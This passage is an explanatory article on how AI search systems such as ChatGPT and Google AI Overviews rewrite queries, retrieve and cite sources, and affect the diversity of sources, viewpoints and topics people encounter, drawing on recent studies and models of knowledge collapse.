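# How AI search shapes the sources and viewpoints people encounter

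## From ranked links to written answers

AI search is web search in which a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, goes through web pages for the user and writes a reply, normally with links to some of those pages. Chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT give such replies, and Google shows them at the top of many results pages as AI Overviews. A conventional search engine returns an ordered list of links and leaves the reading to the user. Users see a tiny part of the web with either kind of search, but they do less of the choosing themselves with AI search, and this affects which websites, subjects and opinions they come across.

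### How a conventional search engine handles a query

Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. Automated programs called crawlers find web pages and download their text, images and videos. Indexing software then analyses each page, identifies the main version among near-identical copies, and stores the result in a database called the index. Google says the index covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items. When somebody types a query, the serving software matches the words against the index, ranks the matching pages and returns the highest-ranked ones in a fraction of a second. The user's location and device can change the results. Google accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking, but advertisers can buy separate places on the results page.

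Suppose a gardener types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's current guide for website owners. She gets a list of links, each with a title and a short extract from the page, called a snippet. The links might lead to a university's gardening advice, a herbicide manufacturer, a forum thread and a video. Google has already done most of the choosing by ranking the pages, and she is very unlikely to see one in four-hundredth place. But she can see several rival sources side by side before she reads any of them. She may skip the manufacturer because it has something to sell, try the forum, dislike it and open the university's page instead. If nothing suits her, she can reword the query. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes this as a division of labor in which Google selected what to show people, and people selected what to read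 and whom to believe.

### One question through an AI search system

The same gardener could put her question to an AI search system. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public record of how chatbots search the web to answer questions. The researchers collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the searches, results and cited links. They also gave the same 1,000 user prompts to models from the four companies behind those chatbots.

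A chatbot's language model first decides whether to search at all, since it can also answer from what it learned in training. The company influences this decision through a system prompt, a set of instructions that users do not normally see. On the 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To find out how much of such a gap comes from the instructions, Amani and colleagues swapped the instructions of two OpenAI models. The o4-mini model searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat, while GPT-5.3-chat went only from 140 to 169 under o4-mini's. So the instructions affect how often a chatbot searches, but the model affects it more. The researchers relied on system prompts that outsiders had reverse-engineered, so the copies may not be exact. The gardener can usually tell from the presence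 of links that a search took place, but she cannot see why it did or didn't. If the model answers from memory, she may not encounter any websites.

Google runs its conventional search for every query, and its systems decide whether to put an AI Overview above the results. Google wrote in *AI features and your website*, an earlier guide for site owners, that Overviews appear only when its systems determine that they are a useful addition to ordinary results. It does not publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues found an Overview for 13.7 percent of the trending queries they tried in spring 2026.

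Once a search is under way, the system replaces the user's words with its own queries, a step called query rewriting. Google calls it query fan-out when several queries go out at once. For the lawn question, Google gives as possible examples a query about the best herbicides, one about removing weeds without chemicals and one about prevention. The gardener had not mentioned chemicals; the model introduced that distinction. Without the chemical-free query, organic gardeners' pages might never come up. In a chatbot, the model can also use words from earlier in the conversation in its queries. Readers of an AI Overview see the answer beneath the words they typed, but not the searches Google ran to produce it. Amani and colleagues could study the chatbots' queries only because users shared their own records.

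Each rewritten query then goes to a search engine chosen by the company, and that choice strongly affects which sources the model receives. Google uses its own index and ranking systems. A page qualifies if it is in the index and can appear in ordinary results with a snippet, provided that its site takes part in Google's generative AI features. The chatbots' engines return quite short lists. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received about 14 links per query and 43 per user prompt, while DeepSeek received about 5 and 14. The engines also favor different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were entirely absent from Claude's, and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu featured prominently only in DeepSeek's. Users of the four chatbots asked different questions, which could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain the complete absence of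 Reddit. A gardener who asks ChatGPT is therefore more likely to have forum threads in her pool of sources than one who asks Claude. Neither gardener chooses the search engine or sees the sources in the order it returned them.

The system selects passages that look relevant from the retrieved pages and gives them to the language model. Retrieving documents first and then writing from them is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The selection of passages is the hardest step to observe. A long university page on lawn care might contribute only one sentence about mowing height, and neither the gardener who asked nor the university would know. The donated records don't show this step either. Amani and colleagues list ranking algorithms and retrieval pipelines among what they could not examine.

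The model then writes the answer, which determines the order of the points, how much space each gets and whether readers learn that gardeners disagree. It combines the retrieved passages with what it retained from training. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and had language models check each claim against the retrieved pages. Human annotators who repeated a sample of these checks agreed in 93 percent of cases. The link directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases, and other links in the same answer supported many more claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages the system retrieved but did not cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in anything retrieved. These unsupported claims were also the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims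 directly followed by a supporting link.

An uncited page that the model retrieved can support a claim without being its source, since the model may well have learned in training that, for example, tall grass shades out weeds. The numbers still show that the links under an answer are an incomplete list of the material behind it.

Choosing those links is the last step and the most visible to the user. The model picks from the retrieved pages and the company designs the display. DeepSeek cited 34 percent of the links that its searches returned, Claude 20 percent, ChatGPT 13 percent and Grok about 2 percent. The cited pages came from higher-ranked domains than the retrieved pages as a whole. Amani and colleagues read this as a preference for authoritative sources, but they used the Tranco list, which ranks websites by popularity and is a better measure of that than of reliability. The gardener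 now has an answer with perhaps four links, which she can open and check as she could have with ranked results, but she can't compare them with the forty or so that the system passed over.

The ranked results still appear below an AI Overview. Users cannot turn Overviews off, but they can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Google also keeps changing how it displays sources. In May 2026 it announced another round of changes to the links in its AI answers (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*), so a study of how people use such links may describe a layout that no longer exists.

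### The products in late 2026

AI Overviews are the form of AI search that people are most likely to encounter without asking for it. According to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), they began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience, and Google released them to US users under their present name a year later. Xu and colleagues cite a Google figure from July 2025 of more than 2 billion users worldwide, which is probably too low by now. They add that many of these users may not realize that a machine wrote the text.

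AI Mode is Google's separate conversational interface, in which an AI answer replaces the usual results page. Google recommends it for comparisons and for questions that would once have taken several searches. Google's *A new era for AI Search* reported in May 2026 that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users a year after its debut. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reported in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. Longer questions tell the system more about users' circumstances, and sometimes their opinions, which it can use to build its searches. Users can also let AI Mode draw on their Gmail and Google Photos, so two people who type the same words may get different answers.

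Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode have become less distinct. In an earlier guide, Google told site owners that the two may use different models and techniques and will therefore show different links. But since May 2026, users have been able to type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context intact. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, described the two as a single search experience in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Most studies treat them as separate products, which was fair when the researchers collected their data.

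Chatbots with web search make up the remaining group. ChatGPT is the largest, with about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That number overstates its reach as a search tool, because people also use chatbots to draft letters, write code and talk. Amani and colleagues collected 690,754 exchanges with ChatGPT, of which 42,273, or about 6 percent, involved a web search, though the share has been climbing. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, gave a better guide to ChatGPT's size as a search tool in an interview summarized in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). He put its volume of search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's. OpenAI counts any request that would once have sent somebody to a search engine, and a different definition would give a different fraction.

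### Source, viewpoint and topic diversity

People who worry that AI search will narrow what the public sees and people who hope it will do the opposite often have different kinds of diversity in mind. Source diversity is the number of different websites or publishers a system shows and how evenly it shows them. Viewpoint diversity is the same measure applied to positions on a disputed question. Topic diversity is how widely the reading of one person, or of a whole audience, spreads across subjects.

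Source diversity can move in the opposite direction from viewpoint diversity or topic diversity. Suppose the gardener wants to know whether to use herbicide at all. One system cites four websites, two that recommend herbicide and two that advise against it. Another cites eight websites, seven in favor of herbicide and one against. The second answer has twice the source diversity but clearly less viewpoint diversity. Over the whole evening, she might open four pages from ranked results, all about lawns. With a quick AI answer, she might open one page about lawns, then ask about a school board election and a sore knee and open one page for each. She would then have seen three sources on three topics instead of four sources on one.

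Sources are much easier to count than viewpoints, since a web address shows which site a page belongs to. To count viewpoints, someone first has to decide what the positions are, and two careful researchers could disagree. One might treat "pull the weeds by hand and spray only what survives" as its own position, while the other treats it as a mild version of the case for herbicide, so their totals would differ. The text of an answer adds another complication, because the model can cite pages from both sides and then present only one side's argument.

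### Gini coefficient and effective number

Research on this topic often measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes. It describes how unevenly a total is divided. To calculate it for websites, researchers average the gap in citation share across every possible pair of sites, then divide by twice the average share. The result is 0 when all sites have equal shares and approaches 1 when one site out of a great many gets all the citations.

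The effective number answers a more concrete question: how many equally used sources would give the same spread as the one observed? It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ is the first source's share of all citations, p₂ the second's, and so on. Suppose that a system draws on five sources with shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The squares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.32, and 1 divided by 0.32 is 3.125. So the five sources give about as much variety as 3.1 equally used ones. The 0.32 has a meaning too. It is the probability that two citations, each drawn at random from the whole pool, lead to the same source.

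The same formula works for viewpoints. In the herbicide example, the first answer has an effective number of 2 viewpoints. The second has about 1.3, because its shares are seven eighths and one eighth.

The two measures can give conflicting results because the Gini coefficient reflects how evenly citations are spread, but not how many sources receive them. The five sources above have a Gini coefficient of 0.36 and an effective number of 3.1. A system that cites only two websites, half the time each, has a Gini coefficient of 0, meaning perfect equality, but an effective number of only 2. The Gini coefficient also depends on which sites the researcher counts. Adding five websites that the first system could have cited but never did raises its coefficient from 0.36 to 0.68, while the effective number stays at 3.1. A comparison between AI search and ranked results can therefore depend on whether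 it includes sites with a share of zero.

The measured effect also depends on whether a researcher counts the sources each person sees or the sources a whole group sees. If twenty gardeners each open one page from ranked results, all on different websites, each sees one source and the group sees twenty. If they all switch to an AI system that gives everyone the same answer from the same five websites, each gardener sees five sources, but the group's total falls to five.

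## Arguments that AI answers narrow or widen exposure

AI search could lead people to read the same things or entirely different things, and media critics have worried about both. Peterson (2024) recalls in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that after the Second World War, many feared a handful of television channels would make audiences alike. The web brought the opposite fear, that people would drift into separate worlds of news and opinion. Writers disagree about which outcome is more likely with AI search, mostly because they make different assumptions about users, the systems and the ranked search results that came before AI answers.

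### Filter bubbles and fragmentation

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned of fragmentation in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that democracy needs citizens to come across material they did not choose in advance and to have some experiences in common. People who can filter everything they read may lose both. The internet activist Eli Pariser worried more about filtering by software. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described services that learn from a person's clicks, show more of the same and treat the next clicks as confirmation. In his account, the person sees less and less that challenges them and cannot tell what the service left out.

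If Pariser's argument holds for AI search, people with different opinions will get different answers to the same question. A system that can consult earlier conversations or a Gmail account has far more information about a person than a record of clicks provides. Sunstein's argument has mixed implications, because giving everyone the same answer would create a common experience, but a system that answers exactly what someone asked leaves little chance of coming across anything unplanned.

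Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, looked for a filter bubble in Google's ranked results. American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved about 333,000 results pages from their screens during the 2018 and 2020 election seasons. The researchers compared the news sites that Google showed, the results that participants followed, and the news sites they visited by any route. Each site had a score from −1 (only Democrats had shared its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans had).

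Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats nearly the same news, but the two groups picked different things from it. In 2020 the average gap between their partisan scores was 0.037 for the sites Google showed them, 0.096 for the results they followed and 0.134 for all their news reading. The first gap is only slightly wider than the one between The Washington Post and The New York Times, and the last equals the one between Fox News and Breitbart, which is well to the right of Fox. The 2018 gaps were wider but came in the same order. Differences in what people typed, and in traits such as age, largely explained even the small gap in what Google showed. The version *Nature* published in 2023 reached the same conclusion with slightly smaller samples. Northeastern University put the 2020 sample at 418 participants. The scores describe whole sites, so a conservative column in a liberal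 newspaper counts as liberal, and people who let researchers watch their browsing may not be typical.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that people who reached news sites through Google Search were more politically mixed than other visitors. The variance in visitors' political positions, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 3.59 per site for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for other visits. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because a site can have a mixed audience while each visitor reads only one side. But it suggests that search sent people to sites they would not otherwise have visited.

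### How the order of results affects opinions

Ranked results are not neutral even without a filter bubble, because some page has to come first and users mostly open what is near the top. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, ran five experiments in two countries and reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. They also reported that the bias could be disguised so that participants showed no awareness of it.

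In a later replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, Epstein and Li (2024) recruited 1,137 US residents who had no strong opinion on their search topic, which was artificial intelligence, fracking, or whether people are born gay. Each participant had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine holding 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages ordered from most to least favorable, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. Every group could open all 30 pages, so only the order differed.

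In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the number of people in the two biased groups who chose the side the ranking favored rose from 124 to 155. Epstein and Li report this as a 25 percent increase. By the same measure, the effect was 30.9 percent for fracking and 17.8 percent for sexual orientation. As a share of all 246 people in both groups in the artificial intelligence experiment, the rise was from 50 to 63 percent. These are large effects for 15 minutes of reading, but the participants had no firm views beforehand, used no other sources and answered immediately afterwards.

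Search results sway elections less than Epstein and Robertson estimated. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* put the effect among voters in a real Indian election at about 12 percent. It also noted that Epstein and Robertson assumed an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, although some voters never use a search engine to learn about candidates.

Search results also depend on the engine and the wording of the query. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (Poudel and Weninger, 2025) compared news searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 57 debate topics, with and without "Biden" or "Trump" added to the query. Bing and DuckDuckGo returned right-leaning sources more often than Google did. Adding a politician's name changed the headlines, and adding "Trump" moved all three engines toward left-leaning sources. Google's first ten results are therefore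 only one possible selection, and an AI answer that differs from them could be better or worse.

### What users lose when they stop comparing sources

The best-known argument that AI answers narrow exposure predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Google researchers proposed replacing lists of documents with a language model that would answer like an expert. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) replied that people learn from the list itself. They imagined someone looking for help to avoid eviction, whose search returns pages from government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. The list lets this person work out what kinds of help exist and which organizations to distrust. A single synthesized paragraph would give them a conclusion without showing the range of sources behind it.

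Comparing results can also show people that they asked the wrong question. Another user described by Shah and Bender wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that it depends on the hospital or insurer. The web addresses in a list of results would show the user this.

Parts of this critique are out of date. Shah and Bender had in mind a model that answered from its training and added links afterwards. Current systems search first, and a good chatbot may well ask which insurer the person has. Their point about comparison still applies to anyone who reads only the answer.

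Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe a move from navigation, where people choose among sources, to synthesis, where they read one answer in one voice. A gardener who sees "Why you should never spray" two lines below "The best weedkillers" in ranked results knows that people disagree. In an AI answer, she learns this only if the model includes it. If this single-voice argument is right, readers of AI answers will know of fewer positions and think questions more settled than they are. The argument assumes that the model leaves disagreement out, but its developer could instruct it to include disagreement.

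Shah and Bender thought that remedy was not enough, because knowing that several viewpoints exist does not help readers much if they cannot tell how widely supported each one is or who supports it. They also warned of false balance, the journalistic error of presenting a fringe idea as equal to a well-supported one. Viewpoint measures can give high scores to false balance. The effective number of viewpoints is highest when every position gets equal space, so an answer about vaccines that gave half its length to the claim that they cause autism would score well.

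### How one answer could widen exposure

The argument that AI answers widen exposure starts from Robertson and colleagues' finding that people choose a narrower range of news than search engines show them. Someone who would never click on an opposing newspaper may still read its argument in an AI answer, because the answer is already on the screen. Opening several pages also takes time, and many people stop after one, so an answer that draws on eight pages gives them something from seven they would have skipped.

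Google made a version of this argument before its AI answers existed. In a 2021 post that Shah and Bender discuss, it gave the example of a hiker who had climbed Mount Adams and wanted to prepare for Mount Fuji. A system that handled the whole task would spare the hiker a series of queries. Query fan-out now works similarly, and it can turn up points the user had not thought of.

AI answers widen exposure to opposing views only if the rewritten queries retrieve those views, the model includes them fairly, and the reader gets far enough down the answer to see them. Users can also undo the effect with their wording, for example by asking for the reasons herbicide is safe. Experiments on selective exposure have tested how often people request only one side. Even a fair summary may be less persuasive than a firsthand account. An organic farmer's explanation of why she stopped spraying could persuade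 a reader in a way that "some gardeners prefer to avoid chemicals" will not.

The effect probably depends on what a person would have done otherwise. Someone who would have opened five pages and compared them loses something with an AI answer, while someone who would have read only the first result may gain.

### A minority view in ten results

A small model with invented numbers makes it easier to compare the two kinds of search. Suppose that a search about clover in lawns returns ten results. Seven explain how to kill it. The other three, ranked fourth, seventh and ninth, say that clover is good for a lawn and should stay. Let 7 percent of users open the fourth result, 3 percent the seventh and 2 percent the ninth, and let each choice be independent of the others. The share of users who open none of the three is

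0.93 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.884

so about 11.6 percent open at least one page that holds the minority view.

If everyone reads the same AI answer, either all users see the case for clover or none do, depending on whether the answer mentions it. Over many such questions, the AI system raises average exposure to minority views if it includes them more than 11.6 percent of the time, or in about one question in nine. That low threshold is a good argument for expecting AI answers to widen exposure.

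The result changes when one looks at groups. Suppose twenty neighbors each search for clover and then share what they read. With ranked results, each has an 11.6 percent chance of reading the minority view, so the chance that at least one of them has read it is 1 − 0.884²⁰, or about 91 percent. Now suppose they all get the same answer from an AI system that includes minority views in half its answers. Each neighbor's chance of reading the view rises to 50 percent, but the chance that anyone in the group has read it falls to 50 percent. AI answers can therefore raise average exposure to minority views while making people's exposure more alike, which leaves more groups with nobody who knows the other side.

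Several of the model's assumptions are too simple. AI answers vary with the wording, the user's history, the product and chance. If every neighbor got an independently written answer with a 50 percent chance of including the clover argument, at least one would almost certainly see it. Real answers fall somewhere between identical and independent, and only data can show where. The model also counts only opened pages, though a person who scans the list may learn from a title alone that some people like clover.

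The 11.6 percent who open such a page may not be the people who would benefit most, either. If a tenth of users already favor clover and make up half of that group, only 6.4 percent of the other users open one. An answer that includes the minority view adds more when readers are more selective.

### Knowledge collapse

What people read affects what they write, and later AI answers draw on that writing. Peterson calls one possible outcome knowledge collapse, in which the available information narrows over time, and so does people's sense of what else would be worth looking for. He starts from the tendency of language models to favor common material. When he asked two small models of the time, Phi-2 and Llama 2, to list twenty languages a hundred times each, Italian came up 508 times and sign languages once. Yet more people use a sign language (about 72 million) than speak Italian (about 68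 million).

His simulation treats knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from only the middle, which covers a little over half of the curve, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a smoothed curve based on the latest 100 samples, and people earn more when their sample moves it closer to the truth. They learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample has earned more. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that current public knowledge is the full range of what there is to know.

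Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that do not overlap. The distance ended at 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20 percent discount (which he reports as 2.3 times further from the truth), and 0.40 with a 50 percent discount.

The collapse depends on the simulation's settings. If AI samples reach two standard deviations from the middle instead of 0.75, cheap AI does little harm. If people learn quickly that rare knowledge has become scarce and valuable, they go back to looking for it. Without new generations of people, the tails shrink but the loss does not get worse over time. The simulation assumes that AI narrows what it passes on, but AI search can fetch obscure pages if its queries and search engine turn them up. Comparing the sources AI search cites with ranked search results can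 help measure how far it cuts off the tails.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) extends the concern to topics. It draws on agenda-setting, the theory that people consider a subject more important when the media give it more prominence. If a few AI systems give everyone the same selection of topics, their owners gain some of the influence over public priorities that newspaper editors and broadcasters once had.

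The feedback loop can also occur through retrieval, without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated systems that retrieved documents written by their own model, and the answers became much less varied. Human-written articles could have the same effect, for example if journalists asked ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then wrote articles from its list. Software that detects AI writing would not flag these articles. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that people who rely on Google's top results have a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

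### Models of shared learning

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyze this loop mathematically. Everyone starts with their own rough estimate of some unknown quantity and repeatedly averages it with the estimates of people they listen to. An AI system collects everybody's beliefs and feeds a summary back. In simplified form:

new belief = (1 − β) × average of the people one listens to + β × AI output

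new AI output = ρ × old AI output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and ρ is how slowly the AI updates. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The economists define the learning gap as the difference between that belief and the plain average of all the starting estimates, which uses everyone's information equally.

When the AI updates slowly, some ways of weighting its training data reduce the gap across a wide range of social networks. When it updates quickly, no weighting does so reliably, because the AI is trained on beliefs it has just shaped. If a majority and a minority group each listen mostly to their own members, weighting the training data toward the majority widens the gap, and the effect grows as the groups become more separate. Extra weight for the minority helps when separation is moderate but can overshoot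 when it is strong. Several local sources, each specializing in one topic, improved learning in every case, and replacing them with a single global system worsened it on at least one topic.

AI search can pick up a new page long before a developer retrains an AI model on it, which would put it nearer the fast end. But in the mathematical model, nobody learns anything new after the first step. On the real web, reporters and researchers keep adding information, and the equations leave out the advantage of retrieving it quickly.

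*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) attributes the harm from AI to people making less effort to learn. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge about stocks and bonds and specific knowledge of her own savings and appetite for risk. Studying gives her both and adds a little to what her community knows. If an AI adviser tells her what to buy, she makes a better decision today but studies less. Her community's general knowledge then grows more slowly, which makes studying less useful for the next person. In the paper's model, general knowledge falls to zero when people readily cut back their effort and the AI is accurate enough. Better pooling of what people have learned has the opposite effect and always raises welfare. AI search both pools what others have written and tailors the result to one person. The paper finds that general knowledge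 can still collapse when AI improves pooling and personal advice at the same time.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how readily people cut back their effort, which nobody has measured. It also rejects the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and this objection has become stronger as AI systems have begun to do original research. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar anticipated part of this by letting AI generate some knowledge by itself. Knowledge then did not collapse all the way to zero, but the same pattern appeared as long as AI could not fully replace human effort.

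*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy* (2026) applies Rogers' paradox, an idea from research on cultural evolution, to people who copy from models and models that copy from one another. In the original paradox, copying takes less effort than finding things out, so copiers multiply. Their information goes out of date as the world changes, until copying is no more beneficial than finding out for oneself and the population is no better off than before. The decline is limited because original work becomes worthwhile again once few people do it. Peterson's quick learners prevent collapse for much the same reason.

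### The incentive to publish

Aral and colleagues argue that AI search could take away the reward for producing original work. Many sites earn money from visitors through advertisements or subscriptions. If an AI answer uses a page and the reader never opens it, the publisher has paid to produce the information and earned nothing. Some publishers would then produce less or close, leaving less information for later answers to use. Language models mostly synthesize other people's information, so they would not fill the gap. Fewer links to small sites would make the problem worse by concentrating the remaining visits on large ones.

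Browsing studies find fewer clicks when an AI summary appears, but Aral and colleagues warn that the figures they cite are associations and do not prove the summaries caused the drop. The argument also assumes that publishers cannot replace the lost income, for example by charging AI companies for access.

People answer programming questions on the website Stack Overflow for free, partly because others come there to ask. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite evidence that activity there dropped because users turned to AI tools, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* puts the decline in public knowledge sharing at 25 percent. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also report less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Both examples concern chatbots in general, so they are indirect evidence about AI search.

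Lost visits would hurt some sources more than others. A herbicide manufacturer benefits when an AI answer repeats its advice, whether or not anybody opens its website, and a university can publish lawn-care advice from its regular budget. An independent gardening magazine funded by advertising needs the visits. If it closes, the manufacturer's advice will make up a larger part of the remaining material that AI answers can cite.

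## Records of how AI systems rewrite questions into searches

An AI answer can pass on an opposing view from the web only if one of the system's searches finds it, and users rarely see those searches. Amani and colleagues could compare the searches with what people had typed because European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They recruited users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and the users requested and donated their histories. The exports include the text of the searches for every chatbot except DeepSeek.

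### How often chatbots search

The table compares the searches in the donated conversations with those in the 1,000-prompt test, which Amani and colleagues ran through the companies' APIs.

| Company's chatbot or model | Exchanges with a search, donated conversations | Prompts with a search, 1,000-prompt test | Queries per searched prompt, donated conversations | Queries per searched prompt, test |
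|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT / GPT-5.3-chat | 6.1% | 14.0% | 3.07 | 2.11 |
| Claude / Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 82.5% | 1.80 | 2.42 |
| Grok / Grok-4.3 | 5.6% | 76.6% | 4.55 | 3.80 |
| DeepSeek / DeepSeek-v4-flash | 4.8% | 58.4% | 2.63 | 2.84 |

Claude searched least in the donated conversations and most in the test, but neither figure shows how often it searches in everyday use today. The test prompts were opening messages from ChatGPT users, and the researchers chose half of them because ChatGPT had searched in response. The 14 and 83 percent figures are therefore useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often people's questions lead to a search. The donated conversations go back to a time when chatbots searched less. Coding sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow were also among the sites Claude's search engine returned most, which suggests that its users asked more about programming,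 a topic that seldom leads to a search.

GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to far fewer of these prompts than ChatGPT had when users first sent them. A model tested through an API can behave differently from the product people use.

Questions about travel, shopping, weather and events led to the most searches, while questions about programming, mathematics and language led to few. ChatGPT searched less often for health questions than for travel questions, so someone who asks about a sore knee is less likely to come across a website than someone who asks about hotels.

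Searching did not always improve the answers' factuality scores. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had used search, it scored 3.50 out of 5, against 2.81 with search switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. A language model assigned these scores. In a sample of 30 answers, its factuality scores were within one point of the human graders' for only two thirds, so the small difference for Claude is weak evidence that search made its answers less factual.

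### Parallel and sequential searching

In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one, received the results and then wrote the next. A model that writes its queries in parallel bases them all on its initial interpretation of the question. If it interprets "clover in my lawn" as a request to kill the clover, every query may be about killing it. A model that searches step by step can correct that interpretation after finding a page in favor of clover, although the first page could also mislead it.

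In the 1,000-prompt test, only OpenAI's model still sent queries in parallel. Grok's and DeepSeek's models switched to sending one at a time. Amani and colleagues think this change probably reflects different instructions.

Later searches in a session also find fewer new sources. *ITER* (2026) analyzed 26,482 search sessions by Tongyi-DeepResearch, a system that carries out long series of searches, and counted how many of the top ten results had not come up earlier in the session. All ten were new in the first search, 7.6 in the second and 6.6 in the third, so three searches found about 24 different pages instead of 30. From the eighth search on, 3.9 were new. Consecutive queries had an average similarity in meaning of 0.657, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.237 for queries from unrelated sessions. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that systems tended to alternate between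 rewriting a query heavily and sending an earlier one again.

ChatGPT's average of 43 links per prompt may overstate the variety of its sources, because Amani and colleagues seem to have counted a page again each time another query returned it. The figure almost exactly equals the average number of queries per prompt multiplied by the average number of links per query.

### Where the words in the queries come from

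Nearly 80 percent of the donated prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the search queries generated from them had fewer than 10 to 15. People typically type two to four words into a conventional search engine. The AI-generated queries may be getting longer. Peec AI, an analytics firm that tracks AI search, reported that ChatGPT's average query grew from about 6 words in October 2025 to about 12 in January 2026, while the number of queries per prompt hardly changed. Its data came from prompts on its own platform, which may differ from what ordinary users ask.

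Amani and colleagues traced the words in each query to the user's latest message, the rest of the conversation, earlier search results or the model's own knowledge. In first queries, about 80 percent of the words matched the conversation history and 30 percent matched the latest message. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because a word can appear in both.

Conversation history can therefore lead two people who type the same question to different sources. For example, two parents might ask a chatbot whether schools should ban phones, one after asking about her son's failing grades and the other after asking how to reach her diabetic daughter during the day. The chatbot might search for "phone ban effect on grades" for the first and "phone ban medical exemptions" for the second. Both searches are sensible, but each parent may miss the other's concern. Amani and colleagues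 did not examine whether the queries also reflect people's opinions from the conversation history.

The evidence on whether AI systems adapt their searches to what they find is mixed. Amani and colleagues report in their main text that queries draw more on earlier results as a search goes on. But their breakdown by chatbot shows that earlier results contributed very little to later queries on ChatGPT and Claude, where the conversation remained the main source. Grok used earlier results more. Martins (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, found a stronger link in 14.44 million requests that outside AI systems sent to an open-source search service. On average, 54 percent of the new words in a query had already appeared in the results of earlier searches. However, Martins studied different systems, mostly not consumer chatbots, and a word's presence in earlier results does not prove that the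 model took it from there. For example, a model searching for lawn weeds would probably use "herbicide" eventually, even if no earlier result had mentioned it.

Queries also became more specific over successive searches. Amani and colleagues had a language model score each query from 1 to 5 on how precisely it identified a time, a place and a thing. "Laptop" scores 1 for the thing and an exact model number scores 5. Human graders agreed with at least 90 percent of these scores. A more specific query can find specialist pages that would rank too low to be seen in a broad search. It can also exclude relevant pages. For example, adding "Ohio" and "2026" to a query may exclude a good British study from 2023.

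A few websites account for much of what these queries return. Amani and colleagues found that ten websites supplied 21.3 percent of the links that ChatGPT received in the donated conversations and 32.3 percent of Grok's. In the 1,000-prompt test, the figures were 47.8 percent for ChatGPT and 29 percent for Grok. The four companies' models received results from different sites in that test, even though the prompts were identical. Amani and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the search engines, but each model also wrote its own queries, and the test cannot fully separate the two causes.

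### Rewriting methods

The donated records show the queries but not how the systems produce them, though researchers have published several methods for doing so. The simplest is paraphrase, in which a language model rewords the question to suit a search engine. Another adds keywords, so that "clover lawn" might become "clover lawn white clover Trifolium repens weed control ground cover". In a third, the model makes up a passage that answers the question. HyDE searches with the passage alone, while Query2Doc searches with both the passage and the question. The passage can contain errors and still work, because it only has to resemble the pages that hold the real answer.

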